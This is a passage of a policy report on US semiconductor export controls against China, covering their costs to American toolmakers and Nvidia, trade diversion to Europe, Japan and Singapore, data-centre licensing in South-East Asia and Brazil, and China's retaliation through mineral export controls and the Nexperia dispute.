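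### Equipment makers kept their sales and moved production

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest US makers of chipmaking equipment, sold more to China as the controls tightened. Gregory Allen found in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which the RAND Corporation funded, that the three companies' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The 2024 figures were partly estimates.

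Much of this growth probably came from stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter rules and bought tools early, and some of those tools were still uninstalled in 2024. That July, the chief executives of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM both warned investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less while they put the tools they already had into use. If so, part of the loss from the controls will appear only after Allen's data end. Chinese toolmakers' gains in 2025 also suggest this.

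Allen argues that the controls shifted demand for advanced tools to other buyers more than they reduced it. If SMIC cannot buy a machine, another chipmaker will need it to produce the same chips. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts that the company bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for silicon wafers, regardless of which country they come from. This reasoning applies well to phone chips, which a factory in Taiwan can sell to anyone, but less well to AI chips, because TSMC cannot freely sell its best ones to the Chinese customers that SMIC would have served.

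American factory workers probably lost more than shareholders did. The three companies sold China 1.6 times as much equipment as the United States exported there in 2021, and 3.1 times as much in 2024. If all of those exports were theirs, the share of their Chinese sales shipped from the United States fell from about 62 per cent to 32 per cent.

Early versions of the controls encouraged US toolmakers to produce abroad because they covered only goods made in the United States. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told analysts that a new rule would affect tools from the company's California factory, but KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Lower costs may also have drawn them there, but industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers now require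 suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to keep US citizens out of their supply chains.

Broader use of the foreign direct product rule removed much of the legal advantage of making restricted tools abroad. It did not bring factories back to the US, and Chinese customers still have a reason to avoid buying from American factories. Allen concludes that half-hearted controls have nearly all the costs of strict ones but few of the benefits.

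Allen also doubts that revenue from China strengthens American technology by paying for research. He argues that if Washington let China buy American nuclear submarines, the revenue would help American shipyards far less than the chance to take the submarines apart would help Chinese ones. The comparison suits chipmaking equipment better than chips, because engineers can learn a great deal by dismantling an etching machine, but dismantling an H200 chip would still leave them without a factory that can make it.

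### What Nvidia lost

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to see because one decision caused much of them. On 9 April 2025, the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which left the company with chips and supply contracts meant for Chinese buyers. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion accounting loss on unsold stock and on purchases it had already promised to make (Nvidia, 2025).

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not deliver another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion more in sales the next quarter, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia shares rise on strong Q1 earnings, despite export control headwinds*. The actual and expected losses total $10.5 billion of sales in less than four months. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count some chips twice, because it covers the cost of chips whose sale price is already in the total.

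The expected $8 billion would have been about 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter. If the H20 earned the company's usual gross margin of about 73 per cent, Nvidia lost nearly $6 billion of gross profit, or $23 billion over a full year at the same rate. The annual loss would be close to the hypothetical $30 billion in the earlier break-even example only if Nvidia sold nothing extra to other customers.

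Nvidia (2026) reported that its revenue in the April quarter of 2026 was 85 per cent higher than a year before. According to the company, revenue had more than doubled by the July quarter, and it reported in November that revenue did so again in the quarter to October.

| Quarter ending in | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $44.1 billion | $81.6 billion | 85% |
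| July | About $46.7 billion | $96.2 billion | 106% |
| October | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | 103% |

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the October 2026 quarter, which was 2 per cent of its revenue. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter without any data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026).

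Nvidia also has ample money for research. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, up 57 per cent in a year. It returned three times as much to shareholders that quarter, $28.1 billion, through dividends and buybacks. More Chinese revenue would probably have gone mainly to shareholders too. A larger market could still justify more research by making each new design more profitable, but that effect must be small for a company whose sales double every year.

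### Did the AI boom hide the cost or remove it?

The answer depends on whether Nvidia could sell the same chips, or use the same factory capacity, for someone else:

Lost sales = sales blocked in China × share that other customers do not replace

In April 2025 the AI boom mostly hid the cost of the controls, because Nvidia's total revenue kept growing. But the company still wrote off H20 stock that it could otherwise have sold, since other customers had little use for such a slow chip. By 2026 the boom had probably removed most of the cost of withholding Nvidia's better chips from China. Memory was scarce, and making H200s for China would have used supplies that Nvidia needed for faster chips it could sell in the United States.

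Chinese buyers would still have pushed up the price. Suppose Nvidia can make only 100 chips. With the controls, it sells all of them to Americans for $30,000 each. Without the controls, Chinese companies buy 20, Americans buy 80 and everyone pays $33,000. The controls cost Nvidia $300,000 in revenue, but American buyers save $240,000 on the 80 chips they would have bought anyway. They also buy 20 more chips, which together are worth about $30,000 more to them than they pay. The country as a whole loses only about $30,000, a tenth of what Nvidia loses.

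These numbers are invented, and the example holds only while supply is fixed. Over several years, higher prices would have encouraged memory makers and TSMC to build more factories, and Nvidia could then have served both markets. In that case, the controls cost the United States some profitable exports even though Nvidia sold every chip it had.

The boom also did little for many other companies. The suppliers in the New York Fed study made all kinds of electronics and machinery, and most of the export-control listings that affected them came before the boom began. Data-centre orders could not replace Qualcomm's sales of phone chips to Huawei, and CSIS warned that the company might lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because Huawei could now get those chips from SMIC.

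If AI spending slumped, US firms would feel costs that the chip shortage now offsets. Washington could then lift the controls, but the H200s held in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing might not let Chinese customers buy from US firms again.

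## How trade was redirected and what third countries gained or lost

After the US controls of 2022 and 2023, Chinese chipmakers bought much more equipment from Europe, Japan and Singapore, while the United States and Taiwan sold China fewer chips. Up to August 2024, the controls redirected China's equipment purchases without reducing them, and part of the increase was probably stockpiling. Countries that host data centres depend on American chips, and since November 2026 five of them have needed the US government's permission for shipments to any non-American operator.

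### Who sold more to China and who sold less

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the broadest study of this trade. It uses monthly export records from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. It covers 32 customs codes: 17 for chipmaking equipment, 13 for chips and related products, and two for wafers and chemicals.

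The researchers studied four rounds of US controls that applied to all Chinese buyers. The first, in June 2020, covered goods for military use and affected one chip code. The second, in August 2022, restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 two months before the main rules. The rounds of October 2022 and November 2023 each affected 11 chip codes and five equipment codes. They left out the Entity List, including Huawei's listing.

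Their method adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose EU sales of a restricted type of machine grow by 80 per cent in China and 20 per cent elsewhere. Sales in China have then risen by a factor of 1.5 relative to sales elsewhere (1.8 ÷ 1.2). If sales of unrestricted products grow by 20 per cent in China and not at all elsewhere, China's general demand for imports accounts for a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the controls are estimated to have raised EU sales of the restricted machines in China by 25 per cent.

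| Exporter | Equipment sales to China | Chip sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21.6% (weakly significant) |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weakly significant) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All except the United States | +66.2% | No clear change |

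The 66.2 per cent increase is worth about $11.45 billion a year compared with the average before the controls.

The fall in US chip exports is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly no change to a 39 per cent fall, and a second method, which counts only months with some sales, puts the fall at 36 per cent. American chip exports to China also began falling in the second half of 2021, about a year before the main rules. Bonnet and colleagues checked for such earlier trends only in other countries' exports, so some of the American decline may have had another cause.

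Taiwan's decline probably mattered more to China, because Taiwan supplied about 38 per cent of China's imported chips in 2024. The foreign direct product rule was meant to cause this decline.

The increase in equipment sales is easier to see, but its estimated size depends on how the researchers account for Chinese demand. Beijing was paying for new chip factories at the time, which needed the kinds of machines that Washington had restricted. When the researchers allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of related products, the estimated increase fell from 66 to 37 per cent. That is still large, though Chinese industrial policy may explain part of it.

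### Did others take America's sales?

Europe's and Japan's gains look like trade diversion, a shift of purchases from a restricted supplier to suppliers in other countries. But American equipment exports to China did not clearly fall, so Chinese chipmakers seem to have bought more from other countries without buying much less from the United States. American companies' share of China's equipment imports still shrank, and they may have lost sales they would otherwise have made in a growing market.

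Customs records also don't show who owns the factory. A machine that Applied Materials builds in Singapore counts as a Singaporean export, and Allen found that American toolmakers were filling a growing share of their Chinese orders from abroad. Some of Singapore's 94 per cent increase may therefore be sales by American companies. In that case, the United States lost factory work, but the companies' shareholders lost much less.

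Europe gained largely through companies such as ASML. Chinese customers who could not get its most advanced lithography machines reportedly bought more of the older models that they were still allowed to buy. Customs codes do not separate the two types, so the increase in exports could have happened even if the most advanced machines were completely blocked.

### Why the loss looks like a small tax

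Bonnet and colleagues also express the fall in US chip exports as the export tax that would have had the same effect:

Equivalent tax = percentage fall in exports ÷ trade elasticity

The trade elasticity is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent. The researchers take 5 as a standard value for manufactured goods. At that value, a 21.6 per cent fall in exports corresponds to a tax of 4.3 per cent, and the larger estimate of 36.1 per cent corresponds to a tax of 7.2 per cent. The equivalent tax is 7 to 12 per cent if buyers find it harder to switch and the elasticity is 3, and 3 to 5 per cent if the elasticity is 7.

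The tax of 4 to 7 per cent is an average over many ordinary chips that the rules did not restrict, so it is not directly comparable with the 25 per cent charge on the H200. Suppose the United States sells China $100 million of processors under one customs code, of which $20 million are advanced AI chips and the rest go into cars and washing machines. A complete ban on the AI chips cuts trade under that code by 20 per cent, which the formula converts into a 4 per cent tax. AI labs would still buy the chips if they cost 4 per cent more, but under the ban they cannot buy any.

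The data also miss much of the trade that Washington cares about most. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so they can reach China without counting as American exports. None of the 32 codes covers computers, so they exclude chips that arrive inside complete servers. The tax equivalent therefore describes the change in ordinary US chip exports reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how hard it became to buy an advanced AI chip.

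By the same formula, European and Japanese toolmakers' equipment sales to China rose as much as they might have if a subsidy had covered 4.5 to 13.2 per cent of the customer's bill.

### An earlier study that found no fall

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues found no general fall in US exports of controlled goods to China between 2017 and 2021 (*Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Hitotsubashi University discussion paper, 2024). They compared sales to China with sales to other countries for every type of product on the US control list with both civilian and military uses, from chemicals to aircraft parts.

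The study's main difficulty was working out which exports the controls covered, because the control list and the customs service classify goods differently. It matched the two classifications by hand, with a table made by the German authorities, and with software that measures how similar two product descriptions are. This produced six alternative lists of controlled goods. On five of them the controls had no clear effect on exports to China, and on the sixth those exports were slightly higher than expected. When controlled goods were compared only with closely related ones, exports were significantly higher on four of the six lists.

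Chinese tariffs on American goods did reduce trade in the same data. On the first list, each extra percentage point of tariff cut US exports by about 2.9 per cent. The method could therefore detect a large, widespread fall.

The controls may have affected too little trade for their effect to be detectable. The longest list of goods covered 40 per cent of US exports to China, but only 0.72 per cent of all US exports to China in 2022, worth $1.1 billion, were shipped under a Commerce Department licence. If all the licensed trade had stopped, exports of the goods on that list would have fallen by less than 2 per cent.

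Deseatnicov and colleagues suggest that American companies accepted the paperwork because the Chinese market was profitable enough to justify it. They also suggest that sales of restricted items fell while sales of unrestricted items under the same customs code rose, as companies prepared for tighter rules. Sales of transport equipment fell, while sales of machinery and precision instruments rose.

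| | Hitotsubashi | Joint Research Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to December 2021 | January 2017 to August 2024 |
| Products | All controlled goods with military and civilian uses | 32 codes in the chip supply chain |
| Exporters | United States | United States and six others |
| US exports to China | No general fall | Chips down 21.6%, equipment unchanged |

The two studies contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. The Hitotsubashi data end ten months before the October 2022 rules, so they are good evidence that the older, scattered controls did little to American trade with China, but they cannot show what the chip controls did. Bonnet and colleagues found no clear fall in American equipment exports even after the October 2022 rules.

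### Stockpiling and the allied controls

Other countries' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose only a little in the first months after a new American rule and much more after about eight months. The October 2022 round was associated with a 28 per cent increase in these sales and the November 2023 round with a 74 per cent increase. Bonnet and colleagues think this may be a lasting change of suppliers, but they also think Chinese companies were buying early. During 2023 Washington was pressing its allies to restrict their own toolmakers, and the Netherlands and Japan did so.

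Buying ahead of a ban can look like a lasting change if the data stop too soon. Suppose a chipmaker that normally buys 10 machines a year expects a ban, so it buys 20 in 2023 and none in 2024. A researcher whose data end in 2023 will report that sales doubled, although the chipmaker bought no more over the two years than it would have without the ban.

China's total imports of equipment almost doubled in December 2023 compared with a year earlier, and growth then eased during 2024. This pattern fits stockpiling or a burst of factory building better than a simple switch of suppliers, which would have left total imports about the same. The warnings that ASML and ASM gave investors in July 2024 also point to stockpiling.

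The Dutch and Japanese controls may have closed part of the gap after that. They applied to particular machines, so they could have blocked the best tools while total sales kept growing. The data end in August 2024, before the United States widened its equipment controls that December. A proper test would need later figures that separate advanced tools from older ones.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that allies should coordinate their controls, and their results suggest that speed matters too. Persuading two other governments took months of diplomacy, which newspapers followed closely, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. If all three governments had acted on the same day in October 2022, the surge in purchases would probably have been much smaller.

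### Third countries as buyers of chips

Most countries do not make chipmaking equipment, and the controls affect them mainly as users of American chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped imports of advanced AI chips by Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Each country's basic allowance through 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips, though companies that passed a security review could have imported more.

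At one to two kilowatts per chip, 50,000 H200s need at most 100 megawatts. By November 2026 Malaysia had 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, ‘Sudden chill amid a boom’). Many of them run ordinary cloud services and will never draw that much, but the cap would have been tight for a country planning so much capacity.

The November 2026 rule relies on licences instead of national caps. Whether a Malaysian company fares better or worse than under a quota depends on how generously the Commerce Department grants licences, and investors cannot plan until that is clear. A developer who has borrowed $500 million at 8 per cent pays $20 million in interest during a six-month wait for chips, while the building sits empty. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that the rule could raise the cost of data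 centres in Thailand.

The Commerce Department has not published country-by-country evidence for the diversion risk it sees in these five places (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). Malaysia and Singapore feature in several smuggling investigations, but the public case for including Brazil is harder to judge.

### What the licences put at risk

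Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved 86 data-centre and cloud-computing projects worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35 per cent of all approved investment.

Shares in Malaysian companies that serve the industry dropped on 17 November, the day after Washington released the rule. One, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 per cent during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that capital had not fled but had become "more selective", and that projects that depend on Chinese customers might struggle to get funding.

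A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia might never appear. But some of that capacity was always speculative. The manager said operators lock in the price of electricity by reserving far more than they need, because the profit from Chinese clients could exceed the penalty for not using it. Cancelling these reservations costs the region much less than abandoning a half-built data centre.

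The exact share of Thailand's data centre capacity linked to China is unknown, but Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts it at 32 to 63 per cent. Data centres that mostly serve online shops and social media should suffer less, because the US rule exempts those uses.

Thai officials have played down the danger to planned Thai projects worth 750 billion baht (more than $20 billion). The Board of Investment says the rule will not affect Thailand because the country's main digital investors are American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026). Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports that the central bank also expects a limited effect.

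The nationality of a data centre's customers matters as well as that of its investors. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) identifies sales of computing capacity to Chinese companies as the main exposure. Even an American operator needs a licence if its data centre supplies significant compute to Chinese customers.

In Brazil, the licences could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centres that it encourages through an incentive scheme called Redata, according to Queiroz (2026) in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*. Brazil also hopes to sell computing to foreign customers. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, argues that the rule is aimed at this business, citing a data centre in the state of Ceará for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. ByteDance could use exempt systems there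 to recommend videos, but the rule would treat training a large AI model on the same kind of chip differently.

### How the governments responded

On 12 November, four days before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the rule was announced, Johari told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what services data centres could still sell to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).

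On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department had earlier resisted doing. Three of the seven were listed under Malaysia, including Speedmatrix, which had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor. The Malaysian government had its investment agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. This went further than American export law requires of a landlord, at some cost to Malaysia's own industry. Malaysia has a strong reason to cooperate because the United States is its largest foreign investor. American investment was about 60 billion ringgit in the same nine months, compared with about 38 billion from China.

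Singapore first defended its reputation, with a government spokesperson saying it did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and suggested that it could help set a standard for trusted data centres (AsiaOne, 2026, *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres*). If Washington eased licensing for data centres that met such a standard, Singapore could gain business from neighbours that took longer to qualify.

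Brazil's government said it was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

### Decoupling or rerouting?

Trade data up to 2024 show some decoupling in chips and mostly rerouting in equipment. American and Taiwanese chip sales to China fell. Other countries' chip sales rose for a few months after each rule and then dropped, by about 36 per cent after ten months, so they filled the gap only briefly. China's own chip exports also fell, by about 18 per cent, and Bonnet and colleagues think Chinese buyers were buying more of the chips made in China.

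China became more dependent on Europe and Japan for chipmaking equipment, at least for a time. But every foreign machine that a Chinese factory installs lets China import fewer chips later, so a shipment that looks like closer integration in the year it arrives may contribute to decoupling for a decade afterwards.

Bonnet and colleagues also looked for goods that might have reached China through South-East Asia. American chip exports to the region did not change significantly after the controls. The other suppliers' equipment exports to the region rose by about 36 per cent, half as much as their exports to China did. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but the region was also building its own factories, and the study did not track where the goods went next. The chip result provides little evidence about smuggled AI servers, because the data exclude computers and end before much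 of the trade that Epoch AI traced through Malaysia.

Customs records don't capture rented computing. When a Chinese lab trained a model in Johor, the chips appeared in trade data only as Malaysian imports. Chinese AI still ran on American hardware, so the two countries' technology was less separate than the trade figures implied. The November 2026 rule is the first serious attempt to close that route. If American tenants take over the space that Chinese companies leave, Malaysia could keep most of its investment while China loses the compute. If they don't, Malaysia will lose investment because of a separation between two other countries.

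## Do the controls cause retaliation and hostility?

The chip controls have provoked Chinese retaliation, but the retaliation that did the most damage followed US tariffs. In December 2024, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after Washington tightened the chip rules. In 2025, two days after a US tariff announcement, China imposed the rare-earth licensing rules that stopped car factories. It is harder to show that the controls made China more hostile in general. The two governments were in dispute over trade and Taiwan long before the controls began in 2022, and their leaders met three times in 2026, more often than in any earlier year of the controls.

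### What China did and when

China refines nearly all the world's gallium and more than half its germanium, which manufacturers use in chips, radar and night-vision equipment. It also dominates rare-earth processing. Since 2023, its main weapon in the technology dispute has been restricting exports of these materials through licences and bans.

| Date | US or allied measure just before | Chinese measure | Reason China gave | Likely trigger |
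|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dutch limits on lithography exports, 3 days earlier | Licences for gallium and germanium | National security | Chip controls |
| October 2023 | Tighter US chip rules, 3 days earlier | Licences for graphite | National security | Chip controls |
| December 2024 | US limits on high-bandwidth memory and 140 Entity List additions, 1 day earlier | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | US abuse of export controls | Chip controls |
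| February 2025 | 10% US tariff, same day | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | National security | Tariffs |
| April 2025 | US tariffs on most imports, 2 days earlier | Licences for seven rare earths | National security and non-proliferation | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | US rule on affiliates of listed companies, 10 days earlier | Worldwide rare-earth licensing | National security | Entity List |
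| August 2026 | US ban on Chinese drones and 43 forced-labour listings | Controls on drone exports and bans on several US organisations | The US measures | Drones and forced labour |

Chinese officials seldom describe controls on mineral exports as retaliation. In 2023 the Commerce Ministry said its licensing rules for gallium and germanium exports did not target any particular country, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called them just the beginning of China's countermeasures.

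The timing of China's controls on mineral exports supports Wei. China announced four between October 2022 and December 2024, and all but the August 2024 control on antimony came within three days of a US or Dutch chip rule. The US and its allies issued about six major chip rules in that period. The three days after each rule add up to about 18 days out of 790, so an announcement on a random date would have had roughly a 2 per cent chance of falling on one of them. US tariffs on China changed little in those years, so they cannot explain the pattern.

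China did not restrict mineral exports in response to the first and broadest rules, issued in October 2022. It filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization that December, and the following May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory chip maker Micron.

### Tariffs, affiliates and the rare earths

Triolo attributes the rare-earth licences of April 2025 to the chip controls, while CSIS attributes them to tariffs. CSIS's explanation is more convincing because, on the day China announced the licences, it also imposed a 34 per cent tariff on American goods, matching the rate Trump had just announced for Chinese goods. That day it also put 11 US organisations on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 chip five days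 later, so that decision cannot have been the cause. However, its blacklisting of dozens of Chinese organisations in late March may have contributed.

China's broadest measure followed an American export control. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Listed companies had often been able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries, and Washington presented the affiliates rule as a way to close that loophole. The rule applied to every industry, not only chips.

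On 9 October China announced a rare-earth regime with a very similar ownership test. It also covered goods made abroad, so a $100 magnet made in Germany would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. Officials would have individually reviewed requests to use rare earths in the most advanced chips. The Commerce Ministry defended the regime by listing the restrictions Washington had introduced since trade talks in Madrid a few weeks earlier, including the affiliates rule. But officials can hardly have drafted the regime in the ten days after that rule came out, so the American rule probably explains the regime's timing better than its content.

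### What the truce suspended

Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed a truce. China promised to effectively eliminate its existing and proposed rare-earth controls and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

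China and the United States each suspended only some of their controls. China paused its October rare-earth export rules for a year but kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. A year later, its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year but kept its limits on chip performance.

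On 9 November 2026 both sides extended most of these suspensions by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) lists the Chinese suspensions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) contains the American one. China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 November that its suspension of the minerals ban would run from 28 November to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

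| Suspended measure | Suspension ends |
|---|---|
| China's rare-earth regime of October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese measures against 27 US organisations, from April 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| An extra 24% Chinese tariff on US goods | 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | 27 January 2027 |

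China never suspended the part of its December 2024 minerals order that bans sales of all dual-use goods to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

Retaliation has also given Beijing some influence over the export controls. Rare-earth shipments stayed low after a first tariff truce in May 2025, so Washington stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China. It lifted that restriction in July, after a deal on rare earths. The same month, Bessent described the H20 restriction as a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in the trade talks. Biden administration officials had insisted that export controls were not negotiable.

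China seems to have noticed that holding back some of its rare earths gives it something to trade the next time Washington tightens a rule. Shen Weizhong, a former Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters in November 2026 that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil their side of a promise all at once, according to AsiaOne.

### Retaliation during the truce

China kept retaliating against the United States in 2026, but over disputes other than chip controls. *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (Wu and Leung, 2026) describes its response that August to a US ban on Chinese drones and the blacklisting of 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. China began reviewing drone exports to the United States case by case. It also banned dealings with six American organisations and with a testing company that had worked with the US agency behind the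 drone ban. China named the American measures it was responding to and stressed its own restraint.

The August response shows that the truce does not prevent Beijing from retaliating within weeks. Its reaction to the November 2026 chip rule was milder at first. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures a day after the rule came out, and a week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban. By then South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had halted some shipments to Chinese buyers because of new American controls, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

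The minerals decision came after the chip rule and concerned the ban that China had imposed over chips in 2024, so it is some evidence that Beijing tolerates such rules. The wider truce extension is not, because it came a week before the rule. China may still be waiting to see how many licences Washington grants to overseas data centres, which have until 17 February 2027 to get them.

### What the retaliation cost

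The best estimate of the minerals ban's cost comes from the US Geological Survey. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions on the U.S. Economy*, published a few weeks before the ban, estimates that a complete cut-off of both metals would reduce US output by about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent. In the earlier break-even example, where the controls gain three months of delay a year, an extra annual cost of $3.4 billion means each month of delay would have to be worth about $1.1 billion more.

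This forecast comes from a model, and it could be too low. It left out antimony, which goes into ammunition and flame retardants, and it put the rise in the price of germanium at about a quarter, while the actual price more than tripled between early 2023 and autumn 2025. The forecast could also be too high, because the ban leaked, much as the chip controls do. Reuters found that in the five months from December 2024, American buyers imported about as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined.

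China's rare-earth licensing requirement of April 2025 did more visible harm. Carmakers need rare-earth magnets for motors, sensors and steering, and few of them held large stocks. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week that May. Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan, reportedly for the same reason, and several European parts suppliers shut production lines. Chinese officials had to approve thousands of applications, so slow paperwork could cause a shortage as easily as a refusal could.

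If tariffs triggered these licences, the stoppages should not count as harm from the chip controls, but the two are still indirectly linked. In response to chip rules, China had tried out licensing on gallium, germanium and graphite for almost two years before it applied the same method to rare earths.

### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute is the clearest case of American export controls leading to stopped factories, though it took decisions by three governments and a company to stop them. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes cheap, simple parts such as diodes and transistors, and a car contains hundreds of them.

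The US government put Wingtech, but not Nexperia itself, on the Entity List in December 2024, in the same package as the new limits on high-bandwidth memory. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from the coming affiliates rule, according to documents that a Dutch court released. The rule took effect on 29 September. A day later the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at the company, and the court suspended the chief executive soon afterwards. Dutch ministers said they acted because of mismanagement and the risk that he would move technology out of Europe, and denied that the US government had pressured them to act.

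On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting. Nexperia made most of its silicon in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of it to China for packaging and testing, so carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, and cut output in the United States and Canada. It expected to lose 110,000 vehicles and about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion, in operating profit.

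China began to exempt civilian orders in November, after the Trump–Xi truce, and the Dutch government suspended its order on the 19th. Part of the shortage came from a dispute inside the company, whose Dutch head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese factory over unpaid bills.

The blame is hard to divide. Without the Entity List and the affiliates rule, the Dutch government would have had less reason to act when it did. But it also had its own complaints about the chief executive, and Beijing chose to respond by stopping shipments of car parts. None of the chips involved had anything to do with AI. One company lost almost a third as much in this dispute as the Geological Survey expected the whole American economy to lose from the gallium and germanium ban.

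### Containment in words and in law

Critics who say the controls make China more hostile can cite its leaders' statements. In March 2023, five months after the first chip rules, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese leaders had rarely named the United States so directly. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Foreign Ministry called the rule on overseas data centres "long-arm jurisdiction", the ministry's usual term for American law applied abroad. The ministry also said the rule broke with understandings between the two sides.

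Xi had other grievances in early 2023, though. Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, had visited Taiwan the previous August, and the US had shot down a Chinese balloon a month before the speech. His words do not show how much each grievance mattered.

There is also good evidence that China modelled its own controls on the American ones. It announced its unreliable entity list in May 2019, about two weeks after the US blacklisted Huawei, and passed an export control law in 2020. Its October 2025 controls borrowed from both the US foreign direct product rule and the US affiliates rule.

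China's new export-control laws are weaker evidence of hostility, because a government would want such tools for any dispute. China has restricted exports in disputes that were not about chips. In 2010, before it had any of these laws, it held back rare earths from Japan after a clash over a fishing boat. In January 2026 it used its new export-control powers against Japan's armed forces after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan.

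### Science and public opinion

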